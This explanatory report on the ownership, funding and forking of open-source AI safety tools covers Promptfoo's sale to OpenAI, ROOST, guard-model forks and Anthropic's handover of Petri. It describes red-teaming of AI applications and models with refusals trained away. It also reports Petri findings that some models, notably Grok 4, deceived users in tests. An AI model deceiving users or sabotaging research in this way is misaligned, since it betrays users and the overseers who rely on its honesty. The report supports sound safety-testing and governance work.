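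Promptfoo tests an AI application by attacking it as a hostile user might. It generates attack messages and sends them to the application, and a grader, usually another AI model, checks whether each attack worked. Ian Webster started it in his spare time while he led a team at Discord, the chat company. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, the company he then co-founded raised $5 million in 2024 and another $18.4 million in July 2025. Venture investors expect to get their money back through a sale or a stock-market listing, so Promptfoo was always likely to get new owners.

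OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month, and that its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, which would be at least 125 companies. The previous July, a little over 30 Fortune 500 companies were using its enterprise platform. Although the two Fortune 500 figures come from different dates, they suggest that many large users paid nothing.

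The founders promised to keep the tool open source and able to test models from many companies. OpenAI also pledged to keep the existing licence.

OpenAI justified the purchase by saying that businesses are giving AI agents access to real work and need to find the weaknesses first and keep records showing that they looked. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running such agents, while continuing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that the sale would give them more resources and access to research on the models. This is an advantage because a company that trains models can fix a weakness in the model itself, whereas an outside tester can only report it.

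Critics focus on neutrality. The newsletter TinyFish argued that developers had used Promptfoo with more than 60 providers because it belonged to nobody, and that "neutrality was the product". It pointed out that OpenAI had announced no governance barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial platform. Another issue drew a comparison with credit-rating agencies before 2008, which charged the issuers whose bonds they rated. On this view, commercial incentives gradually change what gets scrutinised, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

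The comparison is a little unfair to Promptfoo, since users can read its code and choose another grader, which investors couldn't do with a bond rating. The tool had also always belonged to a company that could sell it. But a tool can lose customers over a conflict of interest even if its results are unbiased. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* expects the main damage to be to buyers' trust, since a business that uses several companies' models now has a reason to prefer a tester that none of them owns.

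### What has happened to Promptfoo since

OpenAI has kept its promise about the licence. On November 9, 2026, Promptfoo still had the MIT licence, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Its latest release was two weeks old, and its code had last changed that day. The MIT licence lets anyone put the code into a closed product, so OpenAI could release future versions on closed terms without asking the outside contributors, though the versions already published would stay free.

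**Roadmap.** In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Promptfoo's *Command line* now includes a command that imports data from the Evals dashboard. OpenAI is less likely to abandon the tool now that its own customers rely on it, but the developers also have a strong reason to spend their time on those customers' needs. The tool still supports competitors' models. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, lists releases that added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The roadmap has become harder to follow, though. In July, the newest monthly summary in Promptfoo's *Release Notes* was still January's, so anyone who wanted later news had to read the full list of changes on GitHub.

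**Default graders.** Promptfoo picks a grader based on which company's access key it finds on the user's machine. With an OpenAI key, it uses GPT-6 Sol, according to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*. With an Anthropic key it uses a Claude model, and with a Google key it uses Gemini, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, which still lists GPT-5 for OpenAI. Users can override the choice. Promptfoo relied on OpenAI's models before the sale. An earlier version of its documentation listed GPT-4 as the default, and in October 2025 Microsoft warned users of one of its scripting tools that the Promptfoo-based grader required a model from OpenAI or from Microsoft's OpenAI service.

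The sale still makes the choice of default grader more sensitive. Suppose two companies' models each give in to 50 of 1,000 attacks, and the grader, made by one of those companies, misses one in five failures by its maker's model. The report would then show 40 failures for that model and 50 for the other. A user who wants a neutral grader also has to set it in the right place, because one way of naming the model under test in red-team runs makes that model grade itself, even when the user has named a different grader in the usual setting.

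Promptfoo's open licence covers the code but not the company's servers, which some tests need. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists these tests, including those for harmful content, bias, and medical and financial advice. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* adds that limits on the number of attacks apply even to people who supply their own model. Agent Security Index puts the free allowance at 10,000 a month.

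By default, Promptfoo sends the attack messages, the application's answers and the grading criteria to its own servers if the user has no OpenAI key or ChatGPT login. If the user has an OpenAI key, it sends them to OpenAI through the user's account. An OpenAI competitor that tests its chatbot either way therefore gives the results to OpenAI or to a company OpenAI owns. The competitor can choose another provider for most of the work, but not for the tests that run only on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to share consumers' personal information within its corporate group, but does not cover business customers. None of this shows that OpenAI looks at competitors' results, but a competitor would be wise to get a contract that forbids it.

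**Outside contributions.** Anyone can still submit code. The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors in March, and AppSec Santa later counted 394, but neither count separates employees from outsiders. Under Promptfoo's contributor guide, a provider can be added only if it has lawful access to the models it offers, an identifiable operator, clear rules on data, some evidence that it will last, and features that the generic OpenAI-compatible connection can't handle. These conditions are sensible, but the people who apply them now work for one of the providers and may also remove a provider that stops meeting them. The guide explains how to submit a change but not how to become a maintainer.

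Users who want a tool from a more neutral owner have few choices. Among the other well-known open-source suites, NVIDIA owns garak and Microsoft owns PyRIT. Among commercial testers, Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, Anaconda its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026, and CrowdStrike its purchase of Dreadnode in November. The main exceptions on Agent Security Index's list are Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, from the university ETH Zurich.

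### ROOST's funders and the seats their staff hold

ROOST has no investors to repay, which removes the pressure to sell. It started in February 2025 with $28 million, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. Its founding partners included four companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox) and several philanthropic backers, among them the Knight Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's organisations. François stressed that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization", so companies don't buy a membership tier that includes a seat. She did not break the $28 million down by partner, so an outsider can't tell how badly ROOST would suffer if one of them left.

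All four companies nevertheless have staff on ROOST's governing bodies. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists ten directors, three more than the original board had. They include Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, who is one of the two co-chairs, and Vincent Courson, who works on child safety at Google. The technical design committee has eight members, including one each from Roblox, Discord and OpenAI. Naren Koneru of Roblox is a co-chair of the committee, and François had announced in her launch letter that Roblox would help lead it.

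These people probably know more about moderating large services than almost anyone else ROOST could find. Two directors out of ten can't control the board. The three committee members work for companies that compete for some of the same users, but their interests could still coincide. For example, a default setting that made large services review more blocked messages by hand might raise costs for all three employers. If the three voted together, they would need only two of the other five members for a majority.

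Public rules on conflicts of interest would help outsiders judge such cases. Python's rules on abstaining and shared employers are a good model. *Meet Our Team* lists most members' employers but gives no rule about when members must step aside. For a US charity, outsiders can also check Form 990, the annual tax return that most larger charities must make public. It shows whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy and whether directors must disclose their interests each year. However, the charity doesn't have to publish the policy itself and usually doesn't have to name its donors.

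A safety project could go further by publishing each funder's share of its income every year. It could also require directors to leave the room when the board discusses a funder that employs them, or a setting that would directly affect that funder's products.

### How long the money would last

Suppose a project spends $100,000 a month, takes in the same amount, and has $400,000 in reserve. One funder provides 60% of its income. If that funder leaves, the project is short by $60,000 a month, and the reserve lasts about 6.7 months. If the largest funder instead provides 25% and leaves, the shortfall is $25,000 a month and the reserve lasts 16 months.

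| Largest funder's share | Monthly shortfall if it leaves | Reserve lasts | Reserve needed for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60,000 | 6.7 months | $720,000 |
| 40% | $40,000 | 10 months | $480,000 |
| 25% | $25,000 | 16 months | $300,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 40 months | $120,000 |

A large grant can easily take nine months from the first conversation to the first payment. If a funder that provided 60% of the project's money withdrew, the project would run out before a replacement grant arrived unless it laid people off, and the board would know this when the funder asked for a favour. The board could refuse and look for another funder if the share were only 25%. According to its treasurer, Ruby Central's board felt it did not have that choice.

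The calculation assumes that only one funder leaves. If two funders with 25% each left together, the reserve would last eight months. This is a real danger when all the large funders are AI companies, because an industry downturn could make them cut their donations in the same quarter.

A notice period gives the project more time at little expense. If the 60% funder's contract requires it to keep paying for six months after it decides to leave, the project has nearly 13 months to replace it.

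### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | If a funder leaves | If a funder wants a say | If someone buys the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one funder's share | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Endowment | Helps most | Helps most | Helps only if a nonprofit holds it |
| Public money | Helps while the grant lasts | Replaces a company's wishes with a government's | No effect |
| Nonprofit owns the name | No effect | Helps if its board can refuse money | Keeps the name out of the sale |
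| Binding commitments at the sale | No effect | No effect | Protects whatever the contract covers |

A strict limit on one funder's share can greatly reduce a project's budget. Suppose the project above immediately adopted a 25% limit, while its other funders went on giving $40,000 a month. It could accept only $13,333 from the largest funder, a quarter of the new total of $53,333, and would have to cut its budget almost in half. A gentler rule would give the project three years to reach the limit and put any money above the limit into the reserve until then. US tax law already encourages charities a little to rely less on one funder. A charity that relies on donations normally has to get about a third of its support from the public, and gifts from one private donor count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support.

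An endowment is money that a project invests so that the returns can pay its costs. It gives the most independence, but few projects could raise one. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, an annual budget of $1.2 million requires an endowment of $30 million, slightly more than all the money ROOST started with. Replacing only the contribution of the funder who provides 60% of the budget would still take $18 million.

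Public money suits some tools better than others. A government that pays for a filter may have opinions about what the filter should block, and maintainers who depend on its grant could find those opinions hard to ignore. This is less of a risk for OpenSSL, because a government that funds it wants secure connections, as nearly all of OpenSSL's users do. Inspect also carries less of this risk because it measures what models do and doesn't block people's messages. For a guard model, grants from several governments would be safer than one large grant from a single government, and the grant agreements should leave the policy text to the project.

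If a nonprofit had owned Promptfoo's name, publishing accounts and server-only tests, OpenAI could still have hired all 23 employees and built the code into Frontier. But it would have needed the nonprofit's agreement to call its version Promptfoo or to send updates to existing users. Anthropic gave up this kind of control voluntarily when Petri moved to a nonprofit. Nonprofit ownership is much easier to set up before a project takes investment, because afterwards the name is part of what the investors paid for.

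Binding commitments can survive a change of owner. In 1998 the volunteers behind KDE, a free desktop for Linux, worried about relying on Qt, a toolkit owned by the Norwegian company Trolltech. KDE and Trolltech therefore set up a foundation. If Qt's owner ever goes twelve months without publishing a new free version, the foundation has the legal right to release Qt under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost anything. Nokia later bought Trolltech, and Digia bought Qt from Nokia, but the agreement stayed in force. It works because someone other than the owner holds the right and can use it without proving bad intentions.

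Promptfoo's users received public promises that nobody outside OpenAI has an obvious way to enforce. A contract like Qt's could have required the release of the server-only tests if OpenAI closed the service to competitors or stopped publishing free versions. It might also have let an outside group choose the default grader. Users who dislike what OpenAI does can already copy the open code, but they would have to rebuild the server-only tests. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't closed, so the communities that store their models there and the regulators reviewing the deal still have time to ask for commitments like these.

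## Preparing a fork in case the host fails

A host that has made no binding commitments may still behave well if it knows that people can leave and take the tool with them. ROOST relies partly on this argument. It has ultimate control over its repositories, but anyone may fork them, so it reasons that it must keep offering contributors the best place to work. It calls the freedom to fork "a very real check on that control".

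Hosts fail their users often enough for a prepared fork to matter. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) followed 105 well-known open-source data and AI tools from 2018 to May 2026. The owners of 25 of them restricted the licence, withdrew free features or otherwise cut back the open version.

A host can safely ignore a threat to fork the tool if it knows that the people making the threat could not carry it out. A fork needs a licence that allows it, enough people who understand the tool and are willing to work on it, money for upkeep, and users who will switch to it.

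ROOST's software meets some of these conditions. A service that runs Osprey, or ROOST's review dashboard Coop, on its own machines can keep its copy indefinitely, although ROOST warns that the service then has to install updates itself. Whether anyone would take over development is less clear. In June 2026 ROOST's GitHub page showed 47 copies of Osprey and 31 of Coop, but developers usually make such copies to prepare a contribution, not to start a rival project.

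### Five well-known attempts

The argument worked best at Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. Its host, the company Joyent, was publishing new versions slowly and gave outside developers little say. In December 2014 several of the main developers started a fork called io.js and published its first version a month later. Joyent agreed to hand Node.js to a foundation, and by September 2015 the two projects had merged under rules close to the fork's. Such mergers are rare. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) found that only 7 of about 220 forks had merged back.

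Oracle bought Sun, the owner of the free office suite OpenOffice, in January 2010, and many of the suite's volunteers distrusted Oracle's plans. In September the volunteers left for good and launched a fork, LibreOffice, under their own foundation. They asked Oracle for the OpenOffice name but didn't get it. The major Linux distributions soon replaced OpenOffice with LibreOffice, so many users switched without having to choose. Oracle stopped developing OpenOffice in 2011 and gave it to the Apache Software Foundation rather than to LibreOffice's foundation. OpenOffice still exists, but in 2016 the head of the project raised the possibility of closing it because it had too few developers to fix security holes.

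Terraform, which companies use to set up servers in the cloud, shows that a fork can succeed without the original developers. Its owner, HashiCorp, replaced the open licence with a restrictive one on August 10, 2023, and a group of users launched a fork, OpenTofu, 15 days later. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024). Nearly all of Terraform's developers were HashiCorp employees, and the company carried on without much disruption. More than 100 companies had signed the protest against the licence change, but Foster counted only 31 regular contributors to the fork in its first year, at 11 organisations. One company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines of code. HashiCorp, which IBM bought in 2025, still had the restrictive licence on Terraform in November 2026, according to Scalr, a company that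 contributes to OpenTofu.

Redis, a very fast database, relied much more on outside contributors. In the year before its owner dropped the open licence, twelve regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the changes. The owner announced the new licence on March 20, 2024, and eight days later a group of contributors launched a fork, Valkey. Foster found that all of Redis's regular contributors over the next six months were the owner's employees. Of Valkey's 29 regular contributors in that period, 18 had worked on Redis.

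Both Redis and Valkey have survived. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey's developers had made slightly more changes than Redis's in almost every month. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, reports that Valkey grew from 18 contributors to 49 in 18 months, though Visser's employer, Percona, contributes to Valkey. Neither figure measures how many people use Valkey. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports more than 100 million downloads of one packaged version in *Valkey turns two*, but AWS is Valkey's largest backer, and one customer's systems may download the same package many times. Redis's founder has returned to the project, and in May 2025 its owner added an open licence again, probably in part because of the fork.

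The locked-out RubyGems maintainers launched their own service, gem.coop, 15 days after the second round of removals. It copies every public package from RubyGems.org as it appears, and gem.coop (2025) told users they could switch by changing one line in a file. This makes the service easy to try, but it still depends on RubyGems.org, its competitor. Package authors have been slower to publish there. By March 2026, 166 people had signed up to test publishing (Hansen and Rodríguez, 2026, *update #6*). The maintainers each have one vote, but they have yet to set up the legal cooperative that will own the service, according to gem.coop's *FAQ*.

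Ruby Central's executive director and finance chief have since left, and the organization has said it is in "real financial jeopardy". The fork probably isn't the main cause, because Masiero's *Ruby Central* traces the trouble to the loss of Sidekiq's sponsorship, which came before the fork. The company behind Sidekiq now offers $100,000 a year in grants for three years through a partnership with gem.coop, according to gem.coop's *update #3*. Sponsors can move their support to a fork too, although these grants are for Ruby projects generally and don't pay for gem.coop's upkeep.

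All five tools had open licences before the trouble started, and the possibility of a fork evidently didn't prevent it. That possibility may have deterred other hosts, but a host that quietly drops a bad idea leaves no record. For *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) interviewed 18 developers, several of whom had thought about how to avoid a fork, including by responding promptly and making decisions openly. When their projects were forked, Joyent and Redis changed course, but HashiCorp didn't. InfluxData, another database company, restored an open licence although Dmitrenko lists no fork of its product, so companies sometimes have other reasons to change course.

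### How often forks survive

These cases are famous largely because the forks attracted developers or users, and less successful forks are easy to overlook. Even the larger surveys have this problem. Robles and González-Barahona drew their sample from English Wikipedia, which seldom mentions short-lived forks. Both versions were still active in 95 cases, only the fork in 65, and only the original in 30. But in 44 of those 65 cases, people forked the project because its developers had stopped work or seemed about to. In the whole sample, people started only 29 forks mainly to give the community more say.

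Zhou and colleagues searched GitHub instead of relying on Wikipedia, and identified 15,306 forks that had developed independently. The table covers the 14,254 whose original project was still active when the fork split off.

| Outcome | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both stayed active | 723 | 5% |
| The fork lasted longer | 7,280 | 51% |
| The fork did not outlast the original | 6,251 | 44% |

The middle row may make forking look more successful than it is, because the researchers counted only forks with at least three stars and changes of their own. Some forks that outlasted the original may also have faded. More than half of the developers interviewed had first copied a project to contribute to it, not to break away, and continued alone after the maintainers ignored or rejected their work.

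For a safety tool whose host turns against its users, Foster's count is probably a better guide. Companies had moved about 18 projects from open to restrictive licences since 2018, and only five had forks that lasted. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis made the licence changes that led to all five. The forks also had strong commercial backing. Amazon started the fork of Elastic's search engine, and RedMonk counted 30 Amazon contributors at Valkey. A guard model used mostly by small forums would have no such backer, so its chances of getting a lasting fork are likely to be worse than five in eighteen.

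A project's popularity doesn't ensure that someone will continue it if it fails. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) examined failed projects and found that the typical one had 400 copies on GitHub, but concluded that people rarely use these copies to continue the work.

### The yearly cost of a guard model

Copying a guard model is easy. Llama Guard 4's 12 billion weights take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a fast office connection can download in a little over three minutes. At first, the fork works exactly as well as the original.

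A forked model starts to go out of date. People invent new slang and new ways to disguise a threat, and a service may expand into a language that the model handles badly. The fork's maintainers need newly labelled examples and computing time to retrain the model. They also have to test each new version, because training it to catch one kind of abuse may make it flag harmless messages about something else.

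Suppose the fork employs two engineers at $200,000 a year each. They retrain the model four times a year, using 5,000 GPU-hours each time at $2.50 an hour. (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models, and eight of them running nonstop would take 26 days to reach 5,000 GPU-hours.) They also buy 20,000 new labels at $1 each. The table compares this with an effort that does a quarter as much.

| Yearly cost | Full upkeep | Minimum upkeep |
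|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $400,000 for two | $100,000 for half of one |
| Retraining | $50,000 for four rounds | $12,500 for one |
| New labels | $20,000 for 20,000 | $5,000 for 5,000 |
| Total | $470,000 | $117,500 |

Wages make up 85% of both totals. The prices are assumptions, but if computing doubled in price, the full version would still cost only $520,000. Expert labels would raise the cost more. If the project had to pay nurses $10 a label to judge messages about self-harm, the total would rise to $650,000. The table also leaves out lawyers, outside testers and servers for users who can't run the model themselves.

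A single forum could hardly afford to maintain a fork, but a group of services might. Twenty of them paying $25,000 each would raise $500,000, which is $30,000 more than full upkeep costs. If two dropped out, the project would be $20,000 short. Each service therefore has a reason to wait until the others commit, so the fork may never start even if all twenty want it.

A conditional pledge would help. Each service promises in advance to pay its share for two years, but only if the host breaks a named commitment and the pledges reach $470,000 a year, so nobody risks being the only one to pay. The host can also see that the money exists, which makes the threat to fork more believable than a petition would.

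### Why copies may not disperse power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, because a few companies still control most of the data, the labour that prepares it and the computing power. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that weights are "inert" until someone supplies machines, further training and a usable product. Companies with many users also learn from how people use their systems, while the makers of open models seldom see such data. Volunteers who write tests and collect examples may therefore improve the products of the companies they hoped to escape.

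The guard models Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard all started from their makers' general models. A fork's maintainers can retrain any of these guard models, but they can't produce the next general model to build on. They also lose access to the appeals and corrected mistakes that a large platform collects every day. If they find a better way to detect grooming, the original company can usually copy it.

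However, guard models are much smaller than the systems these critics mostly have in mind. Tan and colleagues themselves accept that people can run smaller open models locally. Meta's Prompt Guard can run on a laptop, and computing accounts for only about a tenth of the yearly cost in the example. A model that reads a written policy also needs retraining less often.

That answers the point about computing fairly well, but not the one about data. A fork also still depends on a large company for the underlying model, although it can choose among several. If Meta stopped publishing models, a community could start again from the permissively licensed Gemma 4. A fork can realistically take control of the policy, the threshold and the timing of updates from its host. That is already a lot for a forum whose members can't discuss their own lives without setting off the filter.

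Tan and colleagues want governments to provide the missing computing and data. There are precedents, such as BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer. Tan and colleagues also describe how European countries divided their public computing among so many language models that no project had enough to build a leading one. Rival forks of a guard model could waste public money in the same way, though on a smaller scale.

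### What a split does to safety

After a split, test results become harder to compare. Suppose the original guard model marks 30 of one chatbot's 1,000 answers as unsafe, and the fork marks 40 of another chatbot's 1,000. If the fork flags 50 answers in a shared sample where the original flags 30, the fork is stricter, and the second chatbot may well be safer despite its higher count. Both projects should publish their results on the same sample with every release. They should also keep the same names for categories whose meaning hasn't changed, so that services don't have to guess whether "harassment" covers the same messages in both.

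After a fork, fixes made in one project often don't reach the other. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 562 of the 723 pairs in which both versions stayed active had exchanged no code since the split. *Reuse and Maintenance Among Divergent Forks* (Wilson, 2023) reviews another study in which related projects mostly developed separately. Developers of Marlin, the software inside many 3D printers, fixed one fault two years after a fork had fixed it. OpenTofu has a built-in way to encrypt its record of a company's servers, but Terraform still does not, according to Scalr.

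Licences can make the exchange one-sided. Redis's owner may use Valkey's code, but Valkey can't take Redis's newer code without giving up its own, more permissive licence. According to Techzine, some contributors questioned this, but the team decided that keeping the licence mattered more. A guard-model fork would have a similar problem if its host stopped publishing training data but kept using the fork's.

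Sharing fixes is also harder for guard models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often copy a few corrected lines from one version to another. The weights of two separately retrained models don't correspond in the same way, so the projects have to exchange examples and each retrain its own model. An attacker who reads about a weakness that one project has fixed can try it on the other, so the two teams need a private way to warn each other before they publish, even if they no longer cooperate on anything else.

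The freedom to fork also covers people who want to remove safeguards. Hugging Face hosts many "uncensored" versions of chat models, whose makers have trained away the refusals. A weakened guard model is less useful to someone who wants harmful answers, because that person can run a chatbot without a filter. The danger is to people who rely on somebody else's filter. A companion app could tell parents that it uses a well-known guard model but run a version that lets sexual messages through. The original project can't recall the weights, but it may be able to stop the app from using its name.

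### Preparations to make before a dispute

At least two organisations besides the host should keep complete, regularly updated mirrors, with at least one somewhere other than GitHub or Hugging Face. The weights are easy to copy, but Robles and González-Barahona point out that bug reports and mailing lists are much harder to fork than code. For a guard model, these records may contain years of evidence about what the filter gets wrong. Each organisation should also check its files against the hashes in the release log, because otherwise it may be preserving a damaged copy.

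**A training recipe.** The project should publish everything that a competent stranger would need to build the model again:

- the exact version of the general model it started from, with a copy if the licence allows one
- the training code and every setting
- the labelled examples, and the instructions given to the people who labelled them
- the test set, with the results that a correct rebuild should give

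Some examples will be too private to publish. The project can leave those with a university or another nonprofit, under a contract that specifies when the holder must pass them to a successor. The transfer should be triggered by a simple fact, as in KDE's agreement over Qt.

Once a year, two people who didn't train the model should rehearse the fork by trying to rebuild the model on rented machines with only the published materials. At the prices above, the computing costs $12,500. A small project could use a tenth of the data and spend about $1,250, which would still reveal most missing files and passwords. The rebuilt weights won't match the originals exactly, so they should compare the two models' behaviour. If the original flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages and the rebuilt model flags 105, the recipe probably works, but if the rebuilt model flags 200, something important is missing.

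A fork usually has to give up the original project's name, as LibreOffice did, unless a neutral organisation owns it. Dmitrenko describes how such ownership helped NATS, a program that passes messages between computers. NATS belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation. In April 2025 Synadia, the company behind NATS, tried to take the project back and put it under a restrictive licence. The Linux Foundation controlled the name, and within weeks Synadia settled and left NATS open.

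A neutral owner can't guarantee free stable releases if its rules cover only the licence. Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs, belongs to the same foundation, but all its core maintainers worked for the company Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant stopped publishing free stable releases and offered them only in its commercial version. The rules allowed this because the code stayed open.

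The charter of a guard-model project should therefore say that the maintainers and registered users may vote to move the name to a new host if the current one does any of the following:

- goes six months without a free release that passes the public tests
- adopts a licence that the charter doesn't allow
- locks out most of the maintainers

Anyone else who forks the model should have to choose a new name and state which version they started from.

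Even after a successful vote, users will stay on the old host if their software still downloads updates from its address. The software should keep that address in a single setting that users can change, as gem.coop's users could, and the project should test the switch during the yearly rehearsal.

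## Judging an arrangement from outside

A service choosing a guard model has to rely on what the project and others have published, because it can't attend the project's fork rehearsal or read its bank statements. The eight checks below follow the steps of setting up an arrangement. Proof is something an outsider can read, count or repeat, rather than a promise, which is only a statement of what somebody intends.

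| Check | Proof | Only a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who holds the control points? | A current list of people who can accept changes, publish packages and replace weights | "Maintained by the community" |
| Licence: can the owner withdraw it, and is the data documented? | The full text of an irrevocable licence beside the files, with the data or a detailed account of it | "Committed to open source" |
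| Charter: who appoints and removes the decision-makers? | A published document with the number of votes each step needs | "Neutral governance" |
| Employers: does one company have a majority? | Names, employers and main clients, with a limit on seats per company | "Members serve as individuals" |
| Conduct: who judges complaints? | A named panel independent of the host, and yearly figures | A standard code with an email address |
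| Logs: can others see releases and changes of access? | A dated record that the maintainers can't quietly edit | "We work in the open" |
| Money: who pays, and how much? | Each funder's share of income, every year | A page of logos |
| Fork: could others carry on? | A report from outsiders who rebuilt the tool or ran it from a copy | A licence that permits forks |

An outsider can do part of the access check alone, because GitHub shows who accepted each change to a public project. Checking the last hundred changes has a 0.6% chance of missing someone who accepts one change in twenty, but a 61% chance of missing someone who accepts one in two hundred. The repository's owner may never accept a change, so only the project can supply the complete list of people with access.

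A project fails a check only if there is evidence that it falls short, for example that one company employs everybody who can approve a release. Missing evidence isn't enough, because a small nonprofit may have a sensible policy on conflicts of interest that nobody has put online. An outsider can fairly mark a check "not public" after searching the project's website, repository and official filings, and asking the project. Until then the check is unanswered. A refusal to answer doesn't prove failure, but a cautious buyer might reasonably treat it as a failure.

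Adding the results into a score would be misleading, because a project could do well on seven checks and still let one person replace the weights overnight. The importance of each check also depends on the tool. Forums that run a filter need a secure licence and a workable fork, while companies whose models are compared in a benchmark will care more about who pays for it.

### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

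Petri tests how a model behaves when given an opportunity to misbehave. The user starts with a seed, a short description of a situation, such as the model finding private information that could clear somebody of blame. An auditor model then simulates the people and systems that the tested model interacts with. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

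Anthropic also used the tool to compare its own models with its rivals'. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), it ran 181 seeds on each model twice, once with a Claude model as auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored all 362 transcripts for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users.

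One of the two winners was also a judge. Using judges from three companies limits the effect of one biased judge. If two judges give a model 0.12 for deception and its maker's judge gives it 0.06, the average falls only from 0.12 to 0.10. But xAI had no model among the judges or auditors, and Anthropic controlled the seeds.

The choice of seeds can move a score further than that. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for deception on 18 of the 181 seeds and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.05. If the maintainers add 18 similar seeds on which the model also scores 0.5, the average rises to 0.09, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic warned that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, a number it called "largely arbitrary". Whoever accepts new seeds and edits the judge's instructions therefore has about as much power over Petri as a guard model's maintainers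 have over its policy and threshold.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri independent of any AI lab so that people across the industry would accept its results as neutral. In *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, Mitchell (2026) points out that Anthropic was giving up direct control of a tool it uses on its own models. He adds that even with an open tool, people still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable and how to test for it.

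**Who can accept changes.** In January Petri's code was in a GitHub account called safety-research. When Anthropic announced the handover, it did not name the people who would be able to accept changes or publish releases, or say whether any of its own staff would keep those rights, so the access check is unanswered.

An outsider can get some idea of what to ask from the history of Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models. Petri's scoring can run inside Inspect. In *A multi agent extension for Petri*, for instance, the judge is an Inspect scorer. Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, but the UK AI Security Institute created it, and the citation in the institute's *Inspect* points to a repository in a UK government account.

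JJ Allaire connects the two organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Announcing Inspect Evals* names him as a member of its technical staff, and its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes him as Inspect's creator and a founder at Meridian. In March 2026, PyPI listed his account on 12 packages, ten of them part of Inspect or built for it. Other people may have the same rights. Still, the government could lock the repository while Allaire went on publishing the package that users install. A similar split between control of the code and publishing rights occurred at RubyGems. Nothing suggests that the two sides disagree, so this is a good time to write down what would happen if they did.

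The institute's red team also helped build Dish, a Petri add-on that tests a model inside the software that normally surrounds it, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. Petri may therefore be independent of AI companies and still have close ties to a government. Most users probably won't mind, since the institute sells no models. But a company whose model the institute tests might want to know who settles disagreements about the add-on.

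Outsiders get their work into Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute counts more than 240 contributors. One of them, Duong, reports in *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect* that the maintainers accepted 28 of his changes to the main program and that Meridian based two packages on his work. This is good evidence that the maintainers welcome contributions, but an outsider can't learn from it how anyone becomes a maintainer or how to appeal if the maintainers reject a seed.

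Anthropic calls Petri open source, but a buyer should read the licence file for the version it intends to use. Petri's seeds, which play a role similar to a guard model's training examples, are well documented. Anthropic published them and explained how its researchers write, filter and revise them.

**Charter, employers and conduct.** Anthropic's announcement contains nothing about Meridian's board, its charter or a panel for complaints. An older Ecosyste.ms record, *Inspect*, lists a licence, readme, changelog and citation file for Inspect, but no governance file or code of conduct. The maintainers may have added them since. All three checks are unanswered for Petri. If Meridian employs most of the maintainers, as a nonprofit that develops the tool might well do, the check on employers depends on who sits on its board.

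**Logs.** Anthropic published a description of the changes in versions 2.0 and 3.0, so outsiders can follow the main releases. The description doesn't cover changes in who has access, which matter most during a handover.

Anthropic did not say whether it pays Meridian. This is the most important gap, because a nonprofit that got most of its income from one AI company would find it hard to publish a bad result about that company's newest model. If Meridian is a US charity that keeps its accounts by calendar year, it can wait until November 2027 to file its Form 990 for 2026. A voluntary list of funders would be quicker and more useful.

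Money can be tight for the people who do this work. Duong received two donations of $10,000 for seven months' work and had been unpaid for the last five. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, help develop shared tools and methods only when they have capacity, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*. A single large donor could gain a lot of influence in such a field, even without seeking it.

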